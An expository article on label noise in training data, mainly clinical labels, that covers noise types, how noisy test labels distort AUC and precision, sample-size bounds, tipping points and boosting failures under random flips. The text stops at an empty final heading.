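# Label noise in training data: why small error rates sometimes do little harm and sometimes a great deal, with clinical labels as the main case

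## Label noise, its kinds, and how its damage is measured

Label noise means wrong labels in the data a predictive model learns from. A label is the answer attached to an example, such as "pneumonia" for a chest X-ray or "benign" for a photograph of a mole. Doctors, clerks and text-processing programs produce these labels in large numbers, and some are wrong.

Models of this kind come from supervised learning, which *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (Diochnos, 2026) describes as a search. A developer supplies examples, each pairing an instance, such as a patient's blood results, with a label, such as ill or healthy. The instance's measured attributes are called its features. The learning algorithm searches a set of candidate functions for the one that disagrees least often with the labels, and that function becomes the model used to make predictions for new patients.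 No step in this procedure distinguishes correct labels from incorrect ones, so a flexible enough algorithm can fit the mistakes as well.

The share of training examples with a wrong label is the flip rate, written η. Damage is not always proportional to η. Researchers have reported models that barely change with a third of their labels flipped and others that lose accuracy at 2%, and these results differ partly because η does not show which labels are wrong. The transition matrix describes the noise more fully. Its entry in row i and column j is the probability that an example of true class i carries the recorded label j. The diagonal holds the probabilities of a correct label, and every row sums to 1. (Some works, including *Estimation of the Label-Noise Transition Matrix with Performance Guarantees via Selective Classification* (2026), swap rows and columns.) For a diagnosis with two outcomes,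 two probabilities determine the whole matrix: the probability that a healthy patient is labeled "ill" and the probability that an ill patient is labeled "healthy".

### Kinds of label noise

Under symmetric noise, every example is equally likely to be mislabeled, and every wrong class is equally likely to replace the true one. With k classes and a noise rate of η, an example receives each wrong label with probability η/(k − 1). A clerk who occasionally hits the wrong key when entering a diagnosis, whoever the patient is, comes close to this pattern. Wei, Deng and colleagues (2024) reviewed 60 medical studies in *Deep learning with noisy labels in medical prediction problems* and found data-entry errors among the sources of noise. Papers define symmetric noise differently, so their noise rates may not be directly comparable. In *Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy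 Labels*, Ma, Hou and colleagues (2025) describe it as a random draw from all classes, including the true one. Under that convention, a nominal rate of 20% in a two-class problem leaves only 10% of the labels wrong.

In class-dependent noise, the probability of a wrong label depends only on the true class. Suppose a language model reads radiology reports and labels each patient's scan as ill or healthy. Its sensitivity, the share of ill patients it labels ill, is 90%. Its specificity, the share of healthy patients it labels healthy, is 99%. It therefore mislabels 10% of ill patients but only 1% of healthy ones.

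With feature-dependent noise, also called instance-dependent noise, the probability of error varies between examples within a class, so each example effectively has its own transition matrix. *Model-agnostic information transfer and fusion for classification with label noise* (2026) gives the example of a blurry X-ray, which is more likely to get a wrong label than a clear one. Wei and colleagues point to malignant lymph node images whose colours and structures closely resemble those of benign ones. To imitate such errors, Ma and colleagues first train a network on clean labels. They then give each image its own flip rate, scattered around the average η, and draw the wrong label in proportion to the network's probabilities for the other classes. If the network gives a second disease a high probability for an image and that image's label is flipped, the false label is therefore likely to be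 that disease.

Much of the theory assumes symmetric or class-dependent noise because this makes the mathematics easier. Oyen, Kucer and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness to Label Noise Depends on the Shape of the Noise Distribution*, doubt that the assumption suits real data. They expect errors to be more common where the evidence is ambiguous, such as when a cancer patient's biomarkers contradict one another. Diochnos uses "noise" only for errors that fall on examples at random, and "poisoning" for deliberate corruption by an attacker who chooses which examples to corrupt, up to a set limit.

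### Why one overall rate can mislead

If 100 of 10,000 patients are ill and errors flip 1% of the labels in each class, one ill patient gets the label "healthy" and 99 of the 9,900 healthy patients get the label "ill". With the 99 ill patients who are still labelled correctly, the dataset has 198 "ill" labels. Half of these are wrong, although 99% of all labels in the dataset are right.

If all 100 errors were instead made on ill patients, no patient in the dataset would be labelled as ill, and a model could learn nothing about the disease. In a population with 5,000 ill patients and 5,000 healthy ones, 50 errors in each class would make only 1% of the positive labels wrong. All three datasets have an overall flip rate of 1%.

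### Four measures of performance

How much harm a study finds also depends on what it measures. Accuracy is the share of predictions that are right. Most medical models output a probability, so calculating accuracy requires a cut-off above which a patient counts as ill. Accuracy is a poor guide for rare conditions. *Reasoning-Enhanced Rare-Event Prediction with Balanced Outcome Correction* (2026) points out that at a prevalence of 1%, a model that calls everybody healthy is 99% accurate even though it misses every patient who is ill.

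AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, requires no cut-off. It is the probability that the model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, with 0.5 for chance and 1 for a perfect ranking. It depends only on the order of the predictions. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, illustrate this with ADNEX, a model that estimates before surgery how likely an ovarian tumour is to be malignant. Dividing all its probabilities by 100 would steer even women at extreme risk away from the right operation but leave the AUC unchanged.

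Precision is the share of flagged patients who are truly ill, and average precision summarises it over all possible cut-offs. It depends strongly on prevalence. A test that catches 90% of ill patients and wrongly flags 5% of healthy ones has a precision of 95% when half the population is ill. When 1% is ill, testing 10,000 people produces 90 true alarms and 495 false ones, so precision drops to 15%. Specialists disagree about whether this dependence on prevalence is desirable. Many machine-learning researchers prefer precision-based measures for rare outcomes because, they argue, AUC makes the model look better than it is. Van Calster and colleagues reject that argument. In their view, AUC properly measures ranking, while the area under the precision-recall curve, which average precision approximates, mixes ranking with prevalence and leaves out the patients whom the model rightly clears.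 Having both measures is useful for studying label noise, since a few false positive labels can change one far more than the other.

Calibration is the agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. If a model is well calibrated, about 20% of the patients it gives a 20% risk will turn out to be ill. A model can rank patients well by risk and still be badly calibrated. In a validation study of 894 women, the ADNEX model had an AUC of 0.91, yet there were 23% more malignant tumours than it predicted.

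Label noise can distort predicted risks without changing how patients are ranked. In the rare-disease example, a model that learned the recorded labels perfectly would assign each patient a probability of 0.01 + 0.98 × the true risk. A patient with a true risk of 1% would get about 2%, but the order of the patients would not change. Menon, van Rooyen and colleagues (2015), in *Learning from Corrupted Binary Labels via Class-Probability Estimation*, proved that class-dependent noise in general preserves this order, as long as the errors are not so frequent that they wipe out the signal. A study that reports only AUC may therefore miss substantial harm that a calibration check would reveal.

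### Errors in training labels and errors in test labels

Errors in training labels can change the model, while errors in test labels change only its score. A perfect model scores only 80% accuracy if 20% of the test labels are wrong. The two effects are easy to confuse because developers often split one dataset at random into training and test sets, which both inherit its errors. A drop in the score may then come from a worse model, worse test labels, or both. To isolate the effect on the model, researchers need a clean test set, whose labels someone has checked and accepted as true. Most of the studies that Wei and colleagues tabulated either had a clean test set or deliberately added errors to the training data; a few trained and tested on the same dataset.

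Chavoshi, Trivedi and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of Label Noise from Large Language Models Generated Annotations*, isolated the effect of label errors on measured performance. They simulated 10,000 patients, a language model that supplied the test labels, and diagnostic models whose true performance was fixed in advance. At a prevalence of 10%, labels with perfect sensitivity and 90% specificity made a flawless diagnostic model appear to have a sensitivity of about 53%. This happened because the labels recorded 900 healthy patients as positive alongside the 1,000 ill ones, and the model's correct negative results for those 900 counted as missed cases. The model's apparent specificity barely changed. At a prevalence of 90%, the pattern reversed, and missed cases in the labels lowered the apparent specificity instead.

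For AUC, there is an exact formula when the test errors are random within each class. Let a be the share of recorded positives that are truly negative, and b the share of recorded negatives that are truly positive. Then, as Menon and colleagues proved in an equivalent form,

measured AUC − 0.5 = (1 − a − b) × (true AUC − 0.5).

The formula adds up three cases for a recorded positive and a recorded negative drawn at random. With probability (1 − a)(1 − b), both labels are right, and the model orders the pair correctly with probability equal to its true AUC. With probability ab, both labels are wrong, and a correct ordering counts as a mistake. In the remaining draws, exactly one label is wrong, so both patients belong to the same true class and the model ranks the recorded positive higher half the time.

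In the rare-disease example a is 0.5 and b is about 0.0001, so a perfect model would measure about 0.75. The same 1% of flips in each class has very different effects at other prevalences:

| Truly ill, per 10,000 | Ill and labelled ill | Healthy but labelled ill | Share of positive labels that are wrong (a) | Measured AUC of a perfect model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 4,950 | 50 | 1% | 0.99 |
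| 1,000 | 990 | 90 | 8% | 0.96 |
| 100 | 99 | 99 | 50% | 0.75 |
| 10 | about 10 | about 100 | 91% | 0.55 |

Other measures change by different amounts on the same labels. With 100 ill patients, the perfect model would still score 99% for accuracy, but its average precision would fall from 1 to roughly 0.52.

The factor (1 − a − b) is the same for every model tested on the same labels, so random errors in the test labels do not, on average, reverse the order of two models, though they shrink the gap between them and make it harder to detect. Anyone who knows a and b can also calculate the true AUC from the measured one. *Semiparametric Receiver Operating Characteristic Analysis* (Chang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) develops such corrections for diseases where the definitive test is seldom practical. Its example is brain tumours, which doctors can identify by MRI at little risk but establish more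 firmly only by biopsy. The paper assumes that a and b are known, for instance from an external validation study, and that a + b is below 1.

They also need the errors to be unrelated to the model's output among patients with the same true status. This is the assumption most likely to fail in a hospital. If MRI tends to miss small tumours and the model gives them low scores, those scores match the label's mistakes, and the model's measured AUC falls by less than the formula predicts or even exceeds the true AUC. Sun, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Likelihood-based Nonparametric Receiver Operating Characteristic Curve Analysis*, note that without this assumption the true ROC curve cannot be recovered from the recorded labels, however many patients there are.

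### Three meanings of "threshold"

Papers on label noise often state a threshold of tolerable error, and the word covers three different quantities.

The tipping point is the flip rate at which a wrong class becomes the most common label for some kind of example, so that a model would learn the wrong answer even from unlimited data. It depends on the noise and the number of classes. For symmetric noise, Oyen and colleagues use the theory of the best possible classifier to derive a tipping point of 50% with two classes and 90% with ten.

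Another measure is the lowest flip rate at which a study finds a statistically significant drop in performance. This rate depends heavily on the size of the study. Suppose noise lowers accuracy from 90% to 89%. With 500 test patients, the standard error of each figure is about 1.3 percentage points, so the drop can't be distinguished from chance. With 50,000, the standard error is about 0.13 points and the drop is clear, although the damage to the model is the same. Reports that harm "begins" at 2% or at 20% may therefore differ only in how many patients, repeated runs and flip rates the studies used.

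A clinic needs to know the flip rate at which a model stops being good enough for its use. According to Van Calster and colleagues, no general value of AUC marks that point, because it depends on the harm of each kind of mistake. They recommend net benefit, which is the share of patients who are true positives minus a weighted share who are false positives. Surgeons commonly operate extensively on ovarian tumours when the probability of malignancy reaches 10%. That threshold accepts nine unnecessary operations for each necessary one, so a false positive counts one ninth as much as a true positive. ADNEX found 414 of the 434 malignant tumours and gave 164 false positives, for a net benefit of 0.44. Performing the extensive operation on all 894 women would have scored 0.43. At this cut-off, ADNEX is only slightly better than operating on everyone, despite its AUC of 0.91, and a modest amount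 of label noise might be enough to remove the difference.

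## Theory: what random flips do to the best possible classifier

Take two classes and symmetric noise with a flip rate of η. A classifier disagrees with a recorded label in two situations. Either the label is right and the classifier is wrong, with probability (1 − η) × true error, or the label is wrong and the classifier is right, with probability η × (1 − true error). If both are wrong they agree, because only two answers exist. Adding the two probabilities gives

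error measured on noisy labels = η + (1 − 2η) × true error.

Angluin and Laird (1988), in *Learning From Noisy Examples*, built their theory of random labelling errors on this equation. Suppose two classifiers have true errors of 5% and 10%, and 30% of the labels are wrong. The classifiers then disagree with 32% and 34% of the labels. The better one still looks better, but its lead has shrunk from five percentage points to two. For any pair of classifiers, as long as η is below 0.5, the order stays the same and the gap is multiplied by 1 − 2η. At 0.5 every classifier disagrees with half the labels, so the labels carry no information, and above 0.5 the worst classifier looks best.

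This holds even if none of the candidate classifiers is good. An algorithm that minimizes disagreements with the noisy labels is still searching for the best candidate, provided it has enough labels to detect the smaller gap.

### How much more data the noise costs

Angluin and Laird calculated how many labels are enough. Suppose an algorithm chooses among N candidate rules, one of them perfect, and the developer wants a rule with a true error below ε, with probability at least 1 − δ. On average, the perfect rule disagrees with a share η of the labels, while any rule with a true error of ε or more disagrees with at least η + ε(1 − 2η). If the sample is large enough to measure every rule's disagreement rate to within half of that gap, no bad rule can beat the perfect one. Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far a sample average is likely to stray from its true value, gives the chance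 of a larger measurement error for a single rule. Adding up these chances over all N rules leads to the bound that Diochnos proves in full:

number of labels ≥ 2 ln(2N/δ) / (ε² (1 − 2η)²).

With a million candidate rules, a target error of 10% and 99% confidence, about 3,800 labels are enough at η = 0 and about 24,000 at η = 30%. The number of rules matters much less because the formula depends only on its logarithm. A trillion candidates would raise both figures by only 72%. Developers seldom know η exactly, so they have to use an upper limit instead. Someone who assumes 30% when the truth is 10% will collect four times as many labels as the formula gives for 10%.

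The factor (1 − 2η) is squared because sampling error falls only with the square root of the number of labels, so an algorithm needs four times as many labels to detect a gap half as wide.

| Flip rate η | Remaining gap (1 − 2η) | Labels needed, relative to η = 0 | Clean labels that 10,000 noisy ones are worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.96 | 1.09 | about 9,200 |
| 5% | 0.90 | 1.23 | 8,100 |
| 10% | 0.80 | 1.56 | 6,400 |
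| 20% | 0.60 | 2.78 | 3,600 |
| 30% | 0.40 | 6.25 | 1,600 |
| 40% | 0.20 | 25 | 400 |
| 45% | 0.10 | 100 | 100 |

As the flip rate rises, the amount of data needed to compensate grows slowly at first and then very steeply. The harm from a given flip rate therefore depends on how much data a team has to spare. A team with ten times the data its task would require with clean labels would still have enough if 30% of the labels were wrong, whereas a team with barely enough data even with clean labels would fall short at 10%.

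The absolute numbers are less dependable than the trend, because the bound gives a sufficient number of labels and fewer may be enough. For perfectly clean labels, Angluin and Laird cite a different bound, (1/ε) ln(N/δ), which gives only 184 labels in the example above. Their noisy-label formula is therefore loose when η is close to zero. Laird later found a tighter noisy-label bound that grows with 1/ε instead of 1/ε². Diochnos adds that the argument extends to infinite sets of candidates. A measure of the set's richness, such as its VC dimension, then replaces ln N, and the factor 1/(1 − 2η)² stays.

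If one of the candidates is perfect, the lowest disagreement rate in a large sample is close to η, so it can also serve as an estimate of the flip rate. This is rarely possible with medical data. A lowest disagreement rate of 14% could mean that 14% of the labels are wrong and the model is perfect, or that 10% are wrong and the best model errs on 5% of patients, because 0.10 + 0.80 × 0.05 = 0.14.

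### Flips added to labels that are already noisy

Many experiments flip labels on purpose in datasets that already contain mistakes. van Rooyen and Williamson (2018), in *A Theory of Learning with Corrupted Labels*, treat each source of error as a matrix and show that successive errors combine by matrix multiplication. For two classes and symmetric noise the result is simple. Let η₀ be the original flip rate and ρ the rate of added flips. A label ends up wrong if exactly one of the two processes flips it, since a second flip repairs the first. The total flip rate is therefore η₀ + ρ − 2η₀ρ, and the remaining gap is

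1 − 2 × total flip rate = (1 − 2η₀)(1 − 2ρ).

If 10% of a hospital's labels are wrong and a researcher flips 20% of all the labels at random, 26% end up wrong, and the gap shrinks to 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48 of its original width. The researcher can observe only the second factor. By the formula, the added flips multiply the data requirement by 2.78 whether the original labels were perfect or poor, because the baseline already includes the effect of the hospital's own errors.

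Random flips at a rate below 50% also never change which label is more common for a given kind of patient. They weaken any pattern in the existing labels, including a wrong one. Experiments that add random flips can show how a learner performs with a weaker signal, but they can't reproduce errors that are concentrated in particular patients.

### Tipping points

The best possible classifier, called the Bayes classifier, uses the exact probability of every class given a patient's features and picks the most probable one. It still makes mistakes when the features are ambiguous. With enough data, a flexible model learns to pick the class that is most probable in the recorded labels. This is the same class the Bayes classifier picks until the noise reaches the tipping point.

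For symmetric noise over c classes, Oyen and colleagues derive the recorded probability of a class as

recorded probability = (1 − cη/(c − 1)) × true probability + η/(c − 1).

This is the same straight line for every class, and it slopes upwards as long as η is below (c − 1)/c. Below that threshold, the most probable class remains the most probable after the flips, which is why ten classes tolerate so much noise. If 80% of labels are wrong, a clear-cut example still gets its correct label 20% of the time, while each of the nine wrong labels appears only 8.9% of the time. For ImageNet, a photograph collection with 1,000 classes, the threshold is 99.9%. In this theory, accuracy on a clean test set stays nearly flat as noise increases, then collapses around the threshold.

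Real errors seldom spread evenly over all the alternatives. When the errors in each class spread over only s other classes, Oyen and colleagues put the tipping point at s/(s + 1), which is 83% for five classes, 67% for two and 50% for one. If doctors who miss a melanoma always record a benign mole, the tipping point for melanoma is 50%, even in a dataset that distinguishes ten skin conditions.

Even that figure holds only for clear-cut cases. Suppose 20% of patients with disease A get the label B, 20% of those with B get C, and 20% of those with C get A. A patient's features leave a 50% probability of A, 45% of B and 5% of C. In the records, patients like this one have label A 41% of the time and label B 46% of the time, so the best classifier trained on them predicts B, even though the flip rate is far below 50%. Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues (2024), in *Label Noise*, give the exact conditions.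 If the features determine the true class, the best classifier is safe as long as the correct label remains more common than each wrong one. If ambiguous cases are possible too, only noise that spreads evenly over the wrong classes is safe for every dataset, though its rate may differ from example to example.

Errors that are more common on difficult cases therefore need not harm the best classifier. With two classes, doctors could mislabel 40% of blurry scans and 1% of clear ones without changing its answers, as long as the risk of error for any given scan were the same whether the patient was ill or healthy. If that risk differs, even a very low overall error rate can change the answers. According to Oyen and colleagues, the most damaging flips change the labels of examples that clearly belong to one class, always to the most plausible wrong class. Such flips create a new boundary where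 there should be none. Suppose 200 of 10,000 patients have an unusual form of a disease, and doctors label 120 of those 200 as healthy. Only 1.2% of all the labels are wrong, but most patients with this form are now labelled healthy, so the best classifier trained on the records will miss all 200.

This kind of damage is nevertheless limited. Flipping a share η of the labels changes any classifier's measured error by at most η. The classifier that looks best on the noisy labels can therefore have a true error at most 2η above that of the truly best one. If 2% of labels are wrong, the loss is at most four percentage points of accuracy, wherever the errors fall. A bigger drop at that flip rate must come from a shortage of data or from the learning method. The limit is less reassuring for a rare disease, because a classifier can miss every patient who has it and still lose no more than four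 points of accuracy.

### Do neural networks reach the limit?

A tipping point applies to an ideal classifier, and an actual algorithm may fail at much lower noise rates. In *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise*, Priebe, Huang and colleagues (2022) proved that certain neural networks can tolerate noise up to the tipping point. They first solve the equation for the recorded probability to obtain the true one, which shows that both probabilities rank the classes in the same order when symmetric noise is below (c − 1)/c. They then use earlier theorems showing that some networks are consistent, meaning that their estimated probabilities converge to the recorded ones as the data grow. A consistent network trained on noisy labels therefore converges to the same error as the best possible classifier, without any correction for noise or knowledge of η.

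An earlier guarantee, for networks with one hidden layer whose training is stopped early, covered noise rates only up to 1/(4(c − 1)), or 2.8% for ten classes. Bounds this low can result from the limits of a proof technique. When Priebe and colleagues trained image-recognition networks on ten-class data with symmetric noise, performance declined very slowly until the noise rate was close to 90%.

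The theorem does not specify how much data a network needs to get near the limit. The consistency results apply only to networks that are enlarged and trained in prescribed ways. For networks with more parameters than training examples, the results require suitable starting values, step sizes and numbers of training steps, and they may not cover a network trained until it has memorised every wrong label.

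### When one class suffers more errors than the other

Clinical errors usually affect ill and healthy patients at different rates. Let m be the share of ill patients whose label says "healthy" and f the share of healthy patients whose label says "ill". For a patient whose true probability of illness is p,

recorded probability = f + (1 − m − f) × p.

Suppose a patient has probability p of being ill. Ill patients get a correct "ill" label in a share 1 − m of cases, and healthy patients get a false one in a share f. The patient's probability of an "ill" label is therefore p(1 − m) + (1 − p)f, which is a straight line in p. The line rises with p whenever m + f is below 1, so class-dependent noise within that limit leaves the order of patients intact. With enough data and a flexible enough model, training on such labels gives the same AUC on a clean test set as training on correct ones.

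Label noise does change the meaning of a cut-off. If the records miss 30% of ill patients and contain no false positives, a patient whose true probability of illness is p has a 0.7p probability of being recorded as ill. A patient with a 60% probability of illness therefore gets a prediction of 42%. Predictions reach 0.5 only when the true probability is 0.5/0.7, or about 0.71, so a developer who keeps the usual cut-off of 0.5 is in effect using 0.71. The cut-off that gives the fewest mistakes for these predictions is 0.35. Menon and colleagues give the general formula, (1 − m + f)/2, where m is the share of ill patients recorded as healthy and f is the share of healthy patients recorded as ill.

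Many clinical decisions use lower cut-offs, such as the 10% for extensive surgery on ovarian tumours, and these shift differently:

| Errors in the training labels | Recorded probability | A cut-off of 0.5 acts as | A cut-off of 0.1 acts as |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% of ill patients missed | 0.7p | 0.71 | 0.14 |
| 5% of healthy patients labelled ill | 0.05 + 0.95p | 0.47 | 0.05 |
| Both of these | 0.05 + 0.65p | 0.69 | 0.08 |
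| 10% of each class flipped | 0.1 + 0.8p | 0.5 | 0 (flags everybody) |

Missed cases mainly distort high cut-offs, and false positives mainly distort low ones. The last row shows symmetric noise, which doesn't affect accuracy at a cut-off of 0.5. Most theorists emphasize this result, but a clinic that acts on a 10% risk would treat every patient.

How many extra mistakes a shifted cut-off causes depends on how many patients fall between the old and the new one. Priebe and colleagues quote a 1992 theorem by Gábor Lugosi in which unequal flip rates, both below 50%, multiply the lowest achievable error by up to 1 + 2|m − f|/(1 − 2 × the larger rate). This maximum factor is 2.5 when the records miss 30% of ill patients, but the error grows that much only if all the patients whose diagnosis the features leave uncertain have a true probability of illness just below 0.71. The model then classifies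 these patients as healthy and is wrong about 71% of them, while classifying them as ill would be wrong for 29%. If the features determine every diagnosis, the lowest achievable error is zero and the shifted cut-off adds no mistakes.

A developer who knows m and f can reverse the shift exactly. Neither is needed to minimise the balanced error, which is the average of the error rate among ill patients and the error rate among healthy ones. Menon and colleagues proved that the classifier with the lowest balanced error on the noisy labels also has the lowest on the true ones. This classifier flags patients whose predicted probability of being recorded as ill is above the recorded prevalence. If 10% of patients are truly ill and the labels miss 30% of them, the recorded prevalence is 7%, and flagging everyone with a prediction above 7% selects exactly the patients with a true probability above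 10%. Menon and colleagues also found strong evidence that, when nothing is known about the noise, the balanced error and the closely related AUC are essentially the only measures for which the best classifier on the noisy labels is also the best on the true ones. This holds for accuracy only in special cases, such as symmetric noise.

### Relative signal strength

Zhu and colleagues measure the damage patient by patient instead of as one overall rate. For two classes, their relative signal strength is

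(recorded probability − ½) / (true probability − ½),

or zero if the result is negative. It compares how clearly the noisy labels favour one class with how clearly correct labels would. Under symmetric noise it equals 1 − 2η for every patient. If the records miss 30% of ill patients, it varies. It is 0.4 for someone who is certainly ill, 0.2 at a true probability of 80% and zero at 60%, where the records favour the wrong answer. At 20% it is 1.2, because missed cases make probably healthy patients look even healthier.

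With more than two classes, the relative signal strength is the lowest ratio found when comparing the leading class with each of the others. Suppose a patient certainly has the second of three diseases, and the probabilities of recording each disease are 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1. The second disease's lead over the first shrinks from 1 to 0.3 and its lead over the third from 1 to 0.5, so the relative signal strength is 0.3.

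Zhu and colleagues then choose a level κ and let w be the share of patients whose signal strength does not exceed it. For two classes, they prove that no learning method can guarantee an excess error, meaning the error above that of the best classifier, smaller than

w/2 + a term proportional to 1/(κ√n),

where n is the number of labels. More data reduce the second term and leave the first untouched. If the noise is symmetric, w can be zero with κ close to 1 − 2η, and keeping the second term constant takes 1/(1 − 2η)² times the data. The growth in Angluin and Laird's bound is therefore a real cost of noise, which a cleverer proof could not remove.

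The same paper shows that choosing the classifier that disagrees least often with the noisy labels, as though they were clean, has an excess error of at most w plus a similar second term. In the worst case, then, ignoring the noise is nearly as good as any alternative for a developer who has only the noisy labels and knows nothing about how the errors arose. A developer who does know can sometimes do much better. With 30% of ill patients missed, the patients between 0.5 and 0.71 have a signal strength of zero, but a developer who knows about the missed cases can lower the cut-off to 0.35 and classify them correctly. Priebe and colleagues conjecture that methods which estimate the structure of the noise will beat those that ignore it, except when the noise is symmetric.

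### What the results assume

Most of these guarantees concern a learner that finds the classifier with the fewest disagreements with the recorded labels, or that estimates the recorded probabilities ever more accurately. Angluin and Laird showed that finding the fewest disagreements is computationally intractable in general, so practical algorithms minimise something easier or restrict the shape of the model. These shortcuts can fail even under symmetric noise. Cannings, Fan and Samworth (2018), in *Classification with imperfect training labels*, demonstrate this with linear discriminant analysis, which draws a straight boundary based on the average of each class and the share of examples in it. They simulated two overlapping classes, one with 90% of the examples and the other with 10%, and flipped 30% of the labels at random. With more data, two flexible methods came close to the best possible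 error of 7.0%: nearest neighbours, which takes a majority vote among the most similar training examples, and the support vector machine. Linear discriminant analysis did not, although the correct boundary in this simulation was a straight line. The flips had raised the recorded share of the rare class from 10% to 34% and pulled the two averages together, so the method put its boundary in the wrong place. With classes of equal size, it would have been unaffected.

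The standard proofs also assume that each example and each error is independent of the others. Hospital data break this assumption when one patient contributes several scans or one doctor repeats the same misjudgement for years. *The Exploration of Error Bounds in Classification with Noisy Labels* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) derives bounds for deep networks that allow examples to depend on one another, as long as the dependence fades with their distance in the sequence. The dependence created by a doctor's fixed habit does not fade. Such a habit is closer to feature-dependent noise, and collecting more of that doctor's records would only reinforce the mistake. Deliberate errors are worse still. If an attacker can replace whole examples, including their features, no algorithm can guarantee an error below 5% once the attacker controls about 4.8% of the data.

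## Theory: why some learners fail at low flip rates

Most practical algorithms do not search for the classifier that disagrees least often with the noisy labels, so the guarantees for that classifier do not apply to them. Some algorithms copy the labels of similar examples. Others minimise a penalty that is easier to work with than the number of disagreements, and large neural networks often train until they reproduce every label, including the wrong ones. As a result, flips that do almost no harm to one learner can ruin another.

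### Copying and averaging

The simplest illustration is nearest neighbours, with a vote among the k most similar training patients. Suppose a new patient belongs to a region where all the true labels agree, such as a group of similar patients who are all ill, and each label is wrong with probability η. With k = 1 the method copies a single label, so its error is η. With k = 5 it errs only if at least three of the five labels are wrong. For any odd k, the error is the binomial probability that more than half of k labels are wrong:

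| Flip rate η | Error when copying 1 neighbour | Error with a vote of 5 | Error with a vote of 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2% | 0.008% | practically 0 |
| 10% | 10% | 0.9% | 0.003% |
| 20% | 20% | 5.8% | 0.4% |
| 30% | 30% | 16% | 5% |
| 40% | 40% | 32% | 21% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

When a learner copies labels, its error rises by one percentage point for each extra percentage point of flipped labels. With voting, error stays flat at low flip rates and then climbs steeply, and adding voters makes the flat part longer.

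Voting only works well where there are enough similar patients. Near the border between two groups, a patient's 15 nearest neighbours might include eight ill people and seven healthy ones. If doctors miss 10% of ill patients and make no other errors, the vote is "ill" only when all eight ill neighbours are labelled correctly, which happens 43% of the time. Even if doctors miss only 2%, the vote is wrong 15% of the time. An isolated group of six ill patients surrounded by healthy ones would lose a vote of 15 even with perfect labels, whereas copying the nearest patient's label would usually find them.

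Drory, Ratzon and colleagues (2020) applied this model to neural networks in *The Resistance to Label Noise in K-NN and DNN Depends on its Concentration*. They found that a network's prediction depends on the labels of the training examples around the new one, and proposed the nearest-neighbour error formula as a first approximation to the network's error. They also concluded that concentrated noise does more harm than scattered noise. For example, when 10% of all labels are wrong and the errors are scattered evenly, a 15-neighbour vote is wrong for 0.003% of patients. If the same errors all fall in one quarter of the regions, 40% of the labels there are wrong, and the vote is wrong for 21% of patients in those regions, or 5.3% of all patients.

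### Boosting and the Long–Servedio theorem

Boosting combines many crude rules, such as "blood pressure above 140", into a weighted vote. An example's margin is the total score of that vote, counted as positive if it agrees with the label and negative if it doesn't. Many boosting methods choose the weights that minimise the total penalty on the margins of all examples. AdaBoost, the best-known method, uses e^(−margin), so a mistake with a margin of −5 gets a penalty of about 148. LogitBoost uses log(1 + e^(−margin)), which gives the same mistake a penalty of only about 5. Both penalties are convex, so each further step in the wrong direction adds at least as much penalty as the one before. Practitioners had noticed that AdaBoost often does badly on noisy data, and they usually blamed its exponential penalty.

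Long and Servedio (2010) proved in *Random classification noise defeats all convex potential boosters* that a gentler penalty is not enough. For any convex penalty that meets a few mild conditions, and any flip rate between zero and 50%, they construct a dataset that a booster using that penalty classifies perfectly when trained on clean labels, but no better than chance when the labels are randomly flipped at that rate.

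The dataset has four examples, all truly positive, and two features. Its design includes a small number γ, set here to 0.01. When 10% of labels are wrong, the weights that minimise LogitBoost's penalty are about 2.3 for the first feature and 18.8 for the second. The last column gives the scores from these weights.

| Example | Copies | First feature | Second feature | Score at 10% flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
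| "Large margin" | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2.3 (right) |
| "Puller" | 1 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.96 (right) |
| "Penalizer" | 2 | 0.01 | −0.01 | −0.16 (wrong) |

A booster could classify all four examples correctly by using the first feature alone. But three of them have tiny values for that feature, so scoring them confidently requires a huge weight, which would give the large-margin example an enormous score. In the noisy data, 10% of the copies of that example have a negative label, and each of those would incur an enormous penalty. The booster therefore keeps the first weight small and raises the second, which has no effect on the large-margin example. Raising the second weight helps the puller five times as much as it hurts each penalizer, so the puller outweighs the two penalizers, and both end up misclassified. An algorithm that only counted mistakes would not need to do this, because a flipped label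 counts as one mistake however confident the score is.

Long and Servedio choose γ after they know the flip rate and the penalty. With γ fixed at 0.01, the same calculation gives no wrong answers at a flip rate of 1% and two at 2%, with the change at about 1.2%. Making the booster fail at 0.1% requires a γ more than ten times smaller. Each dataset of this kind therefore tolerates some noise, but the theorem shows that no single tolerance holds for all of them. It doesn't imply that boosting would fail on a typical hospital dataset at a tiny flip rate.

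They also tested a less artificial version with 21 yes/no features and 4,000 examples, in which a majority vote of the features gives every true label. After they flipped 10% of the labels, that vote would have had a training error of about 10%. Over 100 such datasets, training error averaged 33% for AdaBoost, 30% for LogitBoost and 27% for MadaBoost, which has a still milder penalty. *A more robust boosting algorithm* (Freund, 2009) reports an experiment on the same problem in which LogitBoost gave relatively large weights to the mislabelled large-margin examples and the pullers, but little weight to each penalizer.

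Long and Servedio proved that two common safeguards, stopping after a fixed number of rounds and capping the total weight in advance, do not prevent failure on some datasets. Logistic regression, a standard method for clinical risk scores, minimises the same penalty as LogitBoost over the same kind of weighted sum, so it can fail on similarly constructed datasets.

Researchers disagree about which part of the method causes the failure. Many took the theorem as a case against convex penalties. BrownBoost instead uses a non-convex penalty, which lets it give up on examples it repeatedly misclassifies, and *Non-Convex Boosting Overcomes Random Label Noise* (2014) reports experiments supporting its resistance to random flips. Mansour, Nock and Williamson (2022), in *What killed the Convex Booster?*, trace the failure to the weighted sum. They kept the data, the convex penalties and the general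 boosting scheme, but had the booster build decision trees or nearest-neighbour classifiers. Both made the best possible predictions. A tree can give each group of examples its own score, so it never has to misclassify the penalizers to limit the penalty from the flipped large-margin labels.

The disagreement is partly about emphasis, since changing either the penalty or the type of model can prevent the failure. The trees' success also depends on Mansour and colleagues' assumption that the training data cover every possible case, with many labels for each. A tree that keeps splitting until each leaf holds one patient has nothing to average, so it would copy errors as a single nearest neighbour does.

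### Fitting every label

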